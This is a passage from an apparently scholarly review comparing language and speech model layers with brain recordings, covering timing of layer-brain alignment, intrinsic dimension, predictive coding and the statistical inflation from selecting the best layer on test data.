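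Their regressions run in the opposite direction from an encoding model. At each moment, they use the signals from all the MEG sensors to predict a layer's activations, which they first compress to 50 numbers. The alignment score measures how well all the sensors together predict the layer, so its curve over time can suggest when the brain has information that is also in the layer, but not where in the brain that information is. The sizes of alignment scores and encoding scores aren't comparable.

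Raugel and colleagues took nine layers from each model, evenly spaced between 10% and 90% of its depth, and correlated their depths with their peak times. This correlation, which they call the temporal score, was 0.99 when they averaged the peak times across nine of the main models. GPT-2 XL had the lowest individual score in this group, at 0.85. The group included Mamba and RecurrentGemma, which aren't standard transformers, so the order doesn't depend on the standard transformer design. Untrained versions of the models didn't show this order.

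In Pythia, a family of eight models trained on the same text, the temporal score rose from 0.44 for the smallest model (14 million parameters) to 0.96 for the largest (12 billion). The score also rose with context. A version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 0.19 without context and 0.93 with 1,000 words of context, and most of the rise came within the first 50 words.

The low scores are imprecise because each comes from only nine layers. Even if the layers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the smallest Pythia model would run from about −0.3 to 0.85. The trend across the family is better evidence, with a correlation of 0.87 between temporal score and the logarithm of model size. But larger models also had higher alignment scores, which makes their peaks easier to locate. The smallest model's layers might follow the same order but have peaks too noisy to show it.

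The effect of context has a more direct explanation. Without context, every layer contains only information from a single word. Later layers can't combine that word with the rest of the story, so there is less reason to expect them to match a later stage of comprehension.

The language models BERT and RoBERTa and the speech model Wav2vec 2.0 had much weaker temporal scores, none of them significant. Their alignment scores were similar to those of the other models, so a poor overall match to the brain doesn't explain the difference. All three are bidirectional, meaning they use input from both before and after each point. Listeners don't have access to later input, which may be why the order of these models' layers doesn't match the timing of brain responses. However, the three models are also older and smaller than most of the others and were trained differently, so the direction of context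 may not be the cause.

### Could the order come from the words?

Deeper layers could also peak later because they contain information about the next word. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, cite earlier work showing that information about the current word fades through a language model's layers, while information about the next word builds up. The brain responds to the next word later because the listener hears it later.

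This matters for the podcast study because Goldstein and colleagues predict the response to each word from the model's vectors at the previous word. In "The boat drifted toward the bank," they use the vectors at the second "the" to predict the response to "bank", so that the model, like the listener, hasn't received the word yet. The first layer's vector there mostly identifies "the", while the last layer's mostly contains a guess about the next word, which is "bank" if the guess is right. The last layer should therefore peak later than the first even if the brain processes every word in a single step.

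The length of the time gap between layers is also about right. The podcast has about 5,000 words in 30 minutes, or one every 360 milliseconds, and the gap between the first and last layers in the temporal pole was about 500 milliseconds.

Goldstein and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. They replaced the 46 layers between the first and last with weighted averages of those two, so that the vectors moved in a straight line from one to the other, and repeated this 10,000 times with different weights. The real layers gave a significantly higher lag-layer correlation than the blends, so they contain information related to the timing of brain responses that a simple blend lacks.

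But the control leaves the first and last layers unchanged, so it can't show why those two peak so far apart. The real layers could also follow a curved path from one word to the next, which a straight-line blend wouldn't reproduce. The control therefore makes only the simplest version of the explanation unlikely.

If the order came only from correct guesses about the next word, it should disappear when the guesses are wrong. It disappeared at the front of the superior temporal gyrus but hardly weakened in the inferior frontal gyrus. There, the early layers peaked around 300 milliseconds after word onset for unpredicted words and around onset for predicted ones, which may reflect extra processing of surprising words. Raugel and colleagues also found an order in both the most predictable quarter of words (temporal score 0.92) and the least predictable quarter (0.83). These results suggest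 that correct guesses are not the only cause of the order.

Similarities between neighbouring words are harder to rule out. In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) asked why a word's vector can predict brain activity before the listener hears the word. They replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the story, which can't reflect a listener's predictions. The vectors still predicted the sound before the word began, because each word is related to the ones before it ("Holmes" often follows "Sherlock"). The effect appeared in both the audiobooks that Raugel and colleagues used and the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues used.

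Schönmann and colleagues used only one layer of GPT-2, so they didn't test whether deeper layers peak later, but their method could be used to do so. Researchers could repeat the lag-by-layer analysis, replacing the brain activity with the sound of the story or with fixed word vectors. If the layers still peaked in order, the words alone could produce at least some of the pattern. If the order appeared only with real brain recordings, that would be much stronger evidence for stages of processing.

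*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) offers evidence from reading behavior, which doesn't require matching vectors to brain signals at different times. For each layer, it calculates surprisal, the negative log of the probability that a model gives to the word that comes next. Surprisal from early layers corresponded more closely to how long people looked at a word and how quickly they read at their own pace. Surprisal from later layers corresponded more closely to performance in the Maze task, in which readers repeatedly choose which of two words continues the sentence. That choice takes longer than an eye movement, so the results are compatible with deeper layers matching later processing, although the tasks differ in more than speed.

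### How certain are the correlations?

If the 48 layers were independent, a correlation of 0.85 would arise by chance less than one time in a trillion. But each layer of GPT-2 XL outputs the previous layer's output plus a change, so neighbouring layers tend to peak at similar times whether or not the brain works in stages. Any steady drift in peak times across the layers, even an accidental one, then produces a high correlation.

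Suppose each layer's peak time were the previous layer's plus a random step, equally likely to be earlier or later. With 48 layers, the correlation between depth and peak time would be 0.85 or stronger, in either direction, about one time in four. In half of those cases, deeper layers would peak later. Real layers needn't behave this way, but the example shows how much the usual calculation depends on the layers being independent. Goldstein and colleagues also shuffled the layer numbers 100,000 times to see how often chance gave such a high correlation. Shuffling removes the similarity between neighbouring layers, so this test also depends on independence.

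Consistency across electrodes and patients is better evidence. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a model that let the relation between depth and peak time vary across electrodes and patients, and the overall effect was still significant. Seven of the nine patients had electrodes in the four regions. The patients all heard the same half-hour podcast, so a peculiarity of its text could affect everyone's results. The MEG study provides a valuable replication because it found the same forward order with different listeners and a different text.

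A correlation can also be high when the time differences are small. If nine layers each peaked 5 milliseconds after the one before, the correlation would be 1, although only 40 milliseconds would separate the first peak from the last. The scores of 0.99 and 0.93 therefore need to be read alongside the peak times. Averaging across models or electrodes makes small differences easier to detect, but it can hide how much the order varies. Some groups of layers in GPT-2 XL had the same peak lag, perhaps because the measurements weren't fine enough to separate them.

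A layer's peak time also depends on how researchers define the peak. Raugel and colleagues use the midpoint of the period in which a layer's score is at least 95% of its maximum. If two layers both reach their maximum at 400 milliseconds, but one stays above the threshold from 350 to 450 milliseconds and the other from 350 to 650, their peak times are 400 and 500. A layer can therefore appear to match later brain activity only because its score stays high for longer.

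Deep layers may well match brain responses for longer. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that their activations stay similar over longer stretches of text, probably because they represent things that change slowly, such as the topic. A topic can last for a hundred words, so there is no precise moment at which the brain should match it. Marquardt and colleagues found a similar difference between layers in EEG recordings (electrical activity measured on the scalp) of one person who read for about 51 hours. Early layers were best for identifying the individual word from half a second of EEG, while information about the surrounding passage increased with depth.

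### Order within a region and across regions

The electrode results describe an order in time within each region. Early, middle and late layers all predict a region's activity, but at different moments, and each region has its own correlation between layer and lag. Goldstein and colleagues found that middle layers predicted activity best in several regions, which is evidence against a simple match between successive layers and successive regions.

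Averaging across electrodes could still make a region appear to go through the layers in order when no single site does. Suppose half of a region's electrodes respond at word onset and match early layers best, while the other half respond 300 milliseconds later and match late layers best. The region's average would show early layers peaking first. Goldstein and colleagues checked for this by finding the peak lags separately at each electrode, and deeper layers still tended to peak later. They also found nearly identical average peak times in the two parts of Broca's area, 155 and 152 milliseconds.

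Regions respond at different times. In the same podcast recordings, Hong and colleagues chose the best layer for each electrode and then compared regions. With their smallest GPT-Neo model, predictions were most accurate about 25 milliseconds before word onset in the middle of the superior temporal gyrus, 225 milliseconds after onset at its front, and around 350 milliseconds after onset in Broca's area and the temporal pole. The largest model gave a similar order in time, but its best layers didn't follow the clear order across regions that the smallest model's did, so a region that responds later doesn't necessarily have a deeper best layer.

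The results also depend on whether researchers measure when each layer best matches brain activity or which layer matches it best at each moment. Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding*, which compared the speech model Whisper with the podcast recordings. Early layers matched brain activity best before and around word onset, and middle layers matched it best afterwards. The deepest layers did not become the best match at the end, although they would have if the brain's response followed the whole network from first layer to last.

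A regression that combines all the MEG sensors can't show whether the forward order that Raugel and colleagues found comes from one region going through several stages, several regions becoming active in turn, or both. Schönmann and colleagues estimated where in the brain the signals in these same recordings came from, so researchers could repeat the analysis for separate areas, although MEG's coarse spatial resolution would blur neighbouring ones.

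## Why do early, middle and late layers predict differently?

Layers may differ in how well they predict the cortex because they contain different kinds of information, because they combine information over different stretches of the input, or because the last layers lose general information in producing the network's output. More than one of these explanations could be true, and they are hard to test separately because the properties they involve change together with depth. Most recent tests use language models, where the main question is why the middle layers predict brain activity better than the last ones.

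### What each layer contains

Researchers test what information a layer contains by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover some property of the input from the layer's vectors. Linear probes and encoding models can use only information that a weighted sum can pick out.

Cheng and colleagues probed six text models, three from the OPT family and three from Pythia, with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. Two tests covered surface features of a sentence, namely which of 1,000 words it contained and whether it was short, medium or long. Accuracy on these tests fell with depth. It peaked around the middle layers on the other three tests, which were to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, whether a noun had been replaced with a random one, and whether two clauses were in reverse order.

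They also probed three speech models: the encoder of Whisper and two sizes of WavLM, which learns to fill in hidden stretches of speech and remove noise. The frequencies of the sound were easiest to recover from the early layers, and a word vector for the spoken word was easiest to recover from the late layers.

Cheng and colleagues call the second kind of information semantic in both cases, although the text tests concern word order as much as meaning, and a word vector carries the word's identity as well as its meaning. A text model receives the word's identity as input, while a speech model must compute it from the sound, so the same information can be at the start of one network and near the end of another. This may be one reason the best layers come later in the larger speech models than in the text models.

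Probing shows what information is available in the layers that predict the brain well, but not whether the encoding model uses it, since the probe and the encoding model may rely on different directions in the same vector. A stronger test changes how a model represents meaning while keeping the text the same. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, 2026) does this with captions for 906 pictures from the Natural Scenes Dataset. It uses five language models' representations of the captions to predict activity in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Two are text embedders, which have extra training on tasks such as search and judging how similar two texts are in meaning. They predicted brain activity better than BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 did. The embedders are also newer than the other three, so the extra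 training may not be the only cause.

### How much of the input each layer draws on

In a convolutional network, units in deeper layers depend on larger areas of the image, as do neurons further along the visual pathway. This could explain why deeper layers match later regions. But DINOv3 can combine information from the whole image from its first block, and its layers still match the visual cortex roughly in order. So a steady increase in the area each unit depends on isn't necessary for this order.

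Every block of a language model can draw on all the preceding words, but the amount of context the model has combined with the current word can grow with depth. Researchers can test whether this matters by changing the context while keeping the current word the same.

In *Large language models reveal the neural tracking of linguistic context*, Puffay, Mischler and colleagues (2026) analysed electrode recordings from three epilepsy patients who heard two conversations at once and followed one of them. They predicted the responses from the layers of Mistral. For the conversation the patients followed, layer 0, which contains no context, predicted worse than layers 7 and 8 in all three patients. Scores then levelled off and fell in the later layers.

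The researchers next replaced the words before each target word with the same number of words from an unrelated story. Average scores for the conversation the patient was following dropped in all three patients, by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.005. The target word and the number of layers were the same in both conditions, so the better scores must depend on the right context and not only on further processing of the word itself.

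They also varied the length of the context, using layer 10. For the followed conversation, two patients' scores kept improving as the context grew to include the whole trial so far (a trial had about 138 words). For the ignored conversation, the same patients' scores stopped improving at about 10 tokens and fell between 15 and 50 tokens. The model and electrodes were the same for both conversations, so how much context helps seems to depend on how much of the conversation the listener has taken in.

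The third patient showed neither pattern, perhaps because of having few frontal electrodes and weaker responses. The evidence on context length therefore comes from two people, but it agrees with Proietti and colleagues' finding that middle layers benefit from long contexts. Context can explain why scores rise from layer 0 to the middle of a language model, but not why they fall afterwards, since later layers have access to the same words.

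### The cost of naming the next word

Late layers may predict the cortex less well because the model's task is to predict the next word. After "The boat drifted toward the", the last layer has to give probabilities for words like "bank" and "shore". The model uses information about the boat to make that prediction, but once the likely words are settled, it no longer has to represent the boat in detail. A listener still has to keep the boat in mind, because the story is about it.

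Cheng and colleagues tested whether the layers that best predict the next word also best predict brain activity. For each layer of the text models, they fitted a linear map from its vectors to those of the last layer, then used the model's own output step to calculate surprisal. In all six text models, surprisal fell steadily with depth and was lowest at the last layer. The layer that best predicted brain activity, however, was 40–70% of the way through the model.

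The last layer also has to produce words in a particular language. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a comparison in which models of different languages became more similar up to the late-middle layers and less similar in the final one. In multilingual models, the similarity between languages peaked about three-quarters of the way through. Both results fit the idea that the middle layers represent what a text is about and the last layers turn that into words.

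Whisper's results differ from those of the text models. Cheng and colleagues used only its encoder, which processes the sound and passes the result to a separate decoder that writes the words. The last of the encoder's 32 layers best predicted the fMRI data. That layer may have kept its general information because the decoder chooses the words. But Whisper differs from the text models in many other ways, and none of these studies trained the same model with and without requiring it to produce a word.

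Next-word prediction may not be the only training task that makes a network's last layers worse at predicting the brain. Bavaresco and colleagues' embedders also predicted the brain best from layers before the last ones, although their extra training wasn't next-word prediction. The size of the drop probably depends on how much the network's output differs from what the brain represents. The last layers of a network that names objects represent what is in the picture, and object-selective cortex responds to much the same thing. This could be why the last layers of vision networks often predict higher visual regions well.

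### Intrinsic dimension

If the middle layers contain the richest information, they should differ from the others in ways measurable without brain data. Cheng and colleagues measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which its vectors vary. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is 2 because two numbers specify any point on it. Similarly, a model's vectors may each contain thousands of numbers but lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions.

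They estimated intrinsic dimension with a method called GRIDE, which uses the distances between neighbouring points. On a surface with d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ. To take in twice as many neighbours, r must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a flat sheet and only 1.04 in 20 dimensions. For each point, GRIDE compares the distance to its 2k-th nearest neighbour with the distance to its k-th:

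μ = r₂ₖ / rₖ.

If the points are evenly spread within each neighbourhood, these ratios follow the distribution

f(μ) = d(μᵈ − 1)ᵏ⁻¹ / (B(k, k) × μ^(d(2k − 1) + 1)),

where B is the beta function, which is constant for a given k. The estimate is the value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely. If k is too small, the estimate mostly reflects local noise, and if it is too large, the curvature of the surface distorts it. Cheng and colleagues looked for a range in which changing k made little difference. Halving or doubling their choice moved the layer with the highest dimension by four layers at most.

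For the text models, each point was the vector of the last token in one of 10,000 random 20-word passages. The passages came from a general text collection, not the podcast stories, so the estimate describes how a layer represents language in general. For the speech models, the points came from 10,000 audiobook clips.

The table compares the layer with the highest dimension to the layers that best predicted the brain. The last two columns show rank correlations across each model's layers, and "n.s." means not significant.

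| Model | Layers | Highest dimension | Best for fMRI | Best for ECoG | Dimension and fMRI score | Surprisal and fMRI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 12 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0.90 | −0.62 |
| OPT-1.3b | 24 | 15 | 17 | 15 | 0.82 | −0.82 |
| OPT-13b | 40 | 25 | 29 | 24 | 0.85 | −0.83 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.33 (n.s.) | 0.33 (n.s.) |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 0.91 | −0.39 (n.s.) |
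| Pythia-6.9b | 32 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 0.94 | −0.27 (n.s.) |
| WavLM-base-plus | 12 | 9 | 10 | 7 | −0.14 (n.s.) | 0.85 |
| WavLM-large | 24 | 20 | 19 | 22 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Whisper-large encoder | 32 | 30 | 32 | 31 | 0.97 | −0.98 |

Across the layers of all nine models, dimension correlated with the fMRI scores at 0.72 and with the ECoG scores at 0.43. For the text models alone, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.83.

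If low surprisal made a layer brain-like, the last column would be close to −1 throughout. The OPT models come fairly close, but this is weak evidence for surprisal, because surprisal falls steadily with depth in the text models and ranking their layers by it is the same as ranking them from last to first. The −0.83 for OPT-13b means only that later layers tend to score higher, as they would in any profile that peaks about 70% of the way through. In the two larger Pythia models, which peak earlier, the correlation with surprisal is weak and the correlation with dimension is above 0.9.

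Cheng and colleagues also put dimension and surprisal into one statistical model. For fMRI, encoding score rose by 0.63 standard deviations with each standard deviation of dimension, and surprisal added nothing. For ECoG, both had a significant effect, but dimension's was about four times as large (0.97 versus 0.26).

Two smooth curves with nearby peaks correlate strongly whatever the reason, so the correlation in any single model is not very convincing. Agreement across models is better evidence. The layer with the highest dimension ranges from a third of the way through Pythia-160m to almost the end of Whisper's encoder, and the layer that best predicts brain activity is always within four layers of it.

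WavLM-base-plus is the clearest exception. Its fMRI scores and dimension peak at nearby layers, but the scores don't follow dimension across all its layers. Cheng and colleagues found that the scores came mainly from simple properties of the sound that both the model and the auditory cortex represent, which don't depend on the richer information in the model's later layers.

### Growth during training

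Intrinsic dimension and encoding score also grow together during training. Cheng and colleagues examined eight versions of Pythia-6.9b, saved between step 1,000 and the last step, 143,000. Across layers and versions, the correlation between dimension and encoding score was 0.96 for fMRI and 0.64 for ECoG.

Many things improve during training, so a high correlation between two of them isn't surprising. The position of the layer with the highest dimension is more informative. It changed during training and settled at or next to the layers that best predicted the brain. The network's design stayed the same throughout, so this position can't simply result from how many layers come before and after it.

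### Is dimension a cause or a symptom?

A layer with more independent features gives a regression more predictors, so high dimension alone might improve the predictions. To test this, Cheng and colleagues built high-dimensional features without using any knowledge of language. They gave each word a random vector, multiplied it by a random matrix and applied a wave-shaped function to the result. They made versions with 128 to 2,048 numbers per word and used them to predict the same brain recordings.

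Encoding scores for random features rose with their intrinsic dimension but levelled off at about 0.04 once it passed 150. The best layers of the language and speech models scored above 0.1 with lower intrinsic dimensions.

The random features probably predict so badly because their vectors don't reflect which words are similar in meaning. In a trained model, "dog" and "puppy" have similar vectors, so a regression that has learned how a voxel responds to one can predict its response to the other reasonably well. With random vectors, "dog" is no closer to "puppy" than to "Tuesday", so the regression has to learn about each word separately. The random features also contain no information about the preceding words. Adding more of them therefore gives the regression little that it can apply to a new story.

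Most of a layer's directions also seem unnecessary for predicting brain activity. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, compressed each layer's vectors to fewer numbers before predicting the brain. When they chose the numbers that best predicted brain activity, 1–3% of the original number of dimensions was enough to recover the full encoding score (16 to 48 out of 1,600 for GPT-2 XL). When they chose the numbers that captured the most variation in the vectors, they usually needed hundreds.

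This was true of many kinds of models and layers, so a layer can predict well with a few tens of the right directions rather than thousands. A layer that represents many aspects of language is more likely to include the right directions. Paris and Finn point out that the number may be small because the recordings are coarse, in which case predicting better recordings would require more directions.

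To study cause and effect, Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned WavLM-base-plus, up to its ninth layer, to predict each of three listeners' fMRI responses. Fine-tuning raised the model's encoding score, its intrinsic dimension, and how accurately a probe could recover word vectors. But they changed the score and measured the effect on dimension, so the experiment can't show that raising dimension improves the score.

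A control experiment further weakens the link between intrinsic dimension and brain prediction. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same layer on vectors from Llama 3 8B, a text model, instead of on brain data. The encoding score and the information about words increased again, but intrinsic dimension did not. This fits their conclusion that dimension is a symptom better than their conclusion that high dimension is necessary but not sufficient for good brain prediction. Learning to represent the meaning of language usually raises a layer's dimension and also makes it better at predicting the brain.

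### A study that found no link

Yang and colleagues, whose study of *The Little Prince* found no shared order of layers across languages, also compared each multilingual BERT layer's average encoding score with that layer's surprisal and intrinsic dimension. Surprisal fell with depth, with a sharp drop at the last layer, and intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10 of 12. They concluded that neither measure followed the encoding scores or explained the middle layers' advantage.

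In both studies, surprisal is lowest at the last layer and a middle layer predicts the brain best. Their results on dimension conflict, but the studies used very different measures of it.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six next-word models and three speech models | Multilingual BERT |
| Text used to estimate dimension | 10,000 unrelated 20-word passages | Up to 8,000 tokens per language from the story |
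| Estimator for text models | GRIDE, with k between 16 and 128 | Two nearest neighbours |
| Surprisal at inner layers | A separate linear map for each layer | The model's final output step at every layer |
| Brain recordings | About 20 hours each from three people, plus ECoG | About 95 minutes each from 112 people |

The two-nearest-neighbour method uses the ratio of the distances to a point's first and second neighbours, as GRIDE does with k = 1, so it describes the vectors at a much finer scale. In a story that keeps mentioning a prince, the nearest neighbours of one "prince" may well be other uses of the same word. The estimate might mostly reflect how a word's vector varies with its context, rather than the range of things a layer can represent. However, Yang and colleagues also tried a version of GRIDE and didn't change their conclusion, so the estimator is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

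The model may matter more, because BERT learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so its layers may have different roles from those of a next-word model. The link also doesn't hold for every next-word model. Pythia-160m, which has 12 layers like multilingual BERT, showed no significant correlation for fMRI.

The brain data may matter most, because Yang and colleagues' encoding scores were very low and varied little between layers. Noise can easily move the peak of such a flat profile by several layers, and no measure can be expected to follow the profile closely.

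These results limit Cheng and colleagues' finding more than they contradict it. The link with dimension is well supported for next-word models tested on large amounts of data from a few people, but there is no good evidence that it extends to models like BERT. Researchers could find out whether the model or the data made the difference by running multilingual BERT on the podcast recordings, and OPT or Pythia on *The Little Prince*.

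### Does prediction drive the match?

Next-word prediction, described so far mainly as a drawback, may be the reason language models resemble the brain in the first place. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting words, so the two might arrive at similar representations.

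The main evidence comes from comparing models. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, found that models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the strongest transformers explained close to 100% of the variance that any model could explain, given the noise in the recordings. Caucheteux and King found a similar relation in recordings of 102 people who each saw 400 separate sentences.

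In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) proposed that brains and next-word models both predict a word before it arrives, measure how unexpected it was when it does, and represent it in its context. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) proposed that the brain, unlike a standard language model, predicts over several timescales at once. Adding longer-range predictions to a model's vectors improved their match to brain recordings of 304 people listening to stories.

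Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, reply that models may predict both words and brain activity well for the same reason. To predict words well, a model has to learn about grammar, meaning and topic, which also help predict brain activity. They found that the ability to predict future words was neither the only nor the best explanation of which representations matched the brain. Within a single language model, the representations that best predicted future words were worse than others at predicting brain activity. Cheng and colleagues later found the same difference between layers in more models, but Antonello is an author of both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

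Comparisons between models and comparisons between layers can give opposite results without contradicting each other. Suppose that training on next-word prediction gives a large model better middle layers than a small one. The large model will then be better at predicting both the next word and brain activity, even though its last layer predicts the next word best and a middle layer predicts brain activity best. Next-word prediction would be a good way for a model to learn useful features, but those features needn't be predictions.

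Bavaresco and colleagues' results also support an explanation based on general features. Their participants looked at photographs and never saw the captions, so they had no next word to predict. Language models still predicted their brain activity, and in the two embedders the scores peaked just after the layers with the highest intrinsic dimension. A shared representation of people, animals and places explains this more easily than shared word prediction does.

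The comparison between layers counts against the narrow claim that a layer resembles the brain more the closer it is to the model's final guess. The brain could still be predicting. A listener might predict the topic or general meaning of what comes next rather than the exact word, and middle layers could represent that better than the last one. Paris and Finn found that the few directions that best predict the brain contain more information about how uncertain the next word is than the main directions of variation do. But uncertainty changes with sentence position and many other properties of a text, and they caution that such a result doesn't show which property drives the brain's response.

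Evidence that the brain represents specific words in advance is also open to question. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on Schönmann and colleagues' study, Antonello (2026) concludes that apparent signs of future words in brain activity may come from the statistics of language rather than the brain's own predictions.

### Why do regions differ?

The middle peak in language models now has a reasonable explanation. Scores rise as the layers combine words into a richer representation of the text, then fall as the last layers turn that representation into an output. The differences between regions are harder to explain, because a layer's intrinsic dimension and average surprisal are the same for every voxel.

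Let Dₖ be the dimension of layer k, and suppose that the encoding score of voxel v depends on nothing else:

rᵥₖ = aᵥ + bᵥDₖ.

If bᵥ is positive for every voxel, they all have the same best layer, the one with the highest dimension. The voxels may differ in how well the model predicts them, but the best-layer map has only one colour. For the colours to differ, at least one other property of the layers has to matter more to some voxels than to others. It could be surface information, Sₖ, which fades with depth:

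rᵥₖ = aᵥ + bᵥDₖ + cᵥSₖ.

Voxels with a large cᵥ then have earlier best layers than voxels with a large bᵥ.

The auditory cortex seems to fit this description. Cheng and colleagues mapped how closely each voxel's layer profile followed the intrinsic dimension of OPT-1.3b's layers. In one listener, the correlation averaged 0.73 among the voxels that the model predicted well. The main exceptions were near the primary auditory cortex. The model predicted these voxels well too, so noise can't explain why their profiles didn't follow dimension. The speech models predicted them much better than OPT-1.3b did, as expected if these voxels respond mainly to sound.

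Across all voxels, the better the model predicted a voxel, the more closely that voxel's layer profile tended to follow dimension, with a correlation of 0.58. Cheng and colleagues take this as further support for their account. But a noisy voxel has a noisy layer profile, which can't follow anything closely, so some of this trend would appear even if every voxel responded to the same information.

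Regions could also differ in how much context they use. If frontal regions combine more words than temporal regions do, layers that have combined more context should improve predictions more for frontal regions. Puffay and colleagues' context-length experiment could test this, but their three patients had too few electrodes in too few places to compare regions.

In some cases, neither dimension nor the fading of surface information explains the difference. When Bavaresco and colleagues used similarity analysis, the match with regions for faces and bodies was strongest just after the dimension peak, at layer 24 of one embedder. The match with regions for places was still low at that layer and was strongest near the end of the network, at layer 31. The other embedder showed the same split. Something in the last layers must therefore be relevant to how place regions group pictures, but they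 don't identify what it is. When they used encoding models instead, all three kinds of region had similar layer profiles, so the difference also depends on the method.

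## How much does choosing the best layer on the test data inflate the score?

Researchers often score every layer on the test data and report the highest score as the network's score. That number is too high on average, even if they calculated each layer's score correctly. For a voxel with a true score of 0.10 and 300 independent test points, the excess can range from about 0.01 to more than 0.10. The excess depends mostly on how much the layers' predictions differ.

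### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose 13 people each toss a fair coin 300 times. Each person's share of heads is an unbiased estimate of the true rate, as likely to be too low as too high. But the person with the most heads will have about 164 on average, or 55%, because picking the highest total favours whoever had the best luck.

Cross-validated encoding scores behave in the same way. Because a regression is tested on new data, fitting noise in the training data doesn't raise its score. But the test data contain noise too, and by chance that noise will fit some layers' predictions better than others. If researchers use the test scores to choose a layer, they tend to choose one whose score was raised by chance.

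Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, give a short proof for any choice among predictive models. Let rₖ be the measured score of layer k, and let sₖ be its true score, the average over many repetitions of the experiment. For L layers,

E[max(r₁, …, r_L)] ≥ max(s₁, …, s_L),

where E is the average over repetitions. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, but it also follows from common sense. In every repetition, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best layer, so its average must be at least as high too. The two sides are equal only if the truly best layer always wins.

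Cross-validation also tends to lower the score, because each regression trains on only part of the data and usually predicts slightly worse than one trained on all of it. Tsamardinos and colleagues note that either this loss or the inflation from choosing the best option can be larger, but that choosing among many options with nearly full-sized training sets usually leaves the score too high. When researchers fit on all the training stories and test on separate ones, this loss doesn't occur, so it can't offset the inflation.

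### Calculating the excess

The calculation is simplest if all L layers are equally good, with the same true score s. Let σ be the standard error of each measured score, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two layers. Each score can then be written as

rₖ = s + σ(√ρ × c + √(1 − ρ) × uₖ),

where c is luck that all the layers share and uₖ is luck that belongs to layer k alone. Both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

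Shared luck raises or lowers every layer equally, so it can't affect which one wins, and it averages out to zero over repetitions. Only the separate luck contributes to the excess:

E[max rₖ] − s = σ√(1 − ρ) × m(L),

where m(L) is the expected maximum of L standard normal draws. It is 1.67 for 13 draws and 2.24 for 49, so nearly four times as many layers increase the excess by only a third.

For 300 independent test points, σ is about 1/√300, or 0.058. The table gives the expected score of the highest-scoring layer when every layer's true score is 0.10. A transformer with 12 blocks has 13 layers if its starting vectors count as a layer, and one with 48 blocks has 49.

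| Correlation between layers' errors (ρ) | 13 layers | 49 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

If the layers' errors were independent, the winner would appear about twice as good as it really is. Independence is unrealistic for layers of one network, because they all predict the same noisy recording. If most of the error comes from noise in the recording, ρ is roughly the correlation between two layers' predictions for that voxel, which researchers can calculate. Neighbouring transformer layers often give almost the same predictions, so their ρ may be close to 1, while the first and last layers may differ considerably. The formula uses a single ρ for all pairs, so it gives only a rough estimate of the inflation.

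The 300 points also have to be independent, and successive fMRI scans aren't. The blood response to one moment lasts for several scans, and noise in the scanner drifts slowly. Suppose each scan's correlation with the next is a in the recording and b in the prediction, and that these correlations fade steadily with time. Then n scans are worth about

n(1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

independent points. If a and b are both 0.7, 300 scans are worth about 100 points, and σ rises to 0.10. With ρ at 0.9, the winner's expected score is then 0.15 for 13 layers and 0.17 for 49.

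Counting correlated measurements as independent is a common mistake. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found some form of it in 12% of the papers and suspected it in another 36%. Estimating selection bias from the raw number of scans involves the same mistake and underestimates the bias.

The inflation shrinks quickly if one layer is clearly better than the rest. With two equally good layers, again assuming 300 independent points and ρ = 0.9, the higher score is 0.010 too high on average. If one layer is truly better by 0.02, the higher score exceeds that layer's true score by an average of only 0.003, and if it is better by 0.05, by less than 0.001. The inflation is therefore largest when layers score about the same, as they do in many of the profiles from language studies.

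Choosing the best layer also makes it easier to pass a significance test. If no layer predicts a voxel, each has a 5% chance of passing a test at the usual threshold. The best of 13 layers passes 49% of the time if their errors are independent, and about 12% of the time if ρ is 0.9. To correct for this, researchers can shuffle the recording many times, note the highest score of any layer each time, and compare the best layer's actual score with those maxima.

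### From voxels to whole networks

Averaging over thousands of voxels cancels random errors but doesn't remove this inflation. If researchers choose a separate best layer for every voxel, each voxel's score is too high on average, and so is the average of all the scores. With 13 layers and ρ at 0.9, an average over 90,000 such voxels would look very precise but still be about 0.03 too high.

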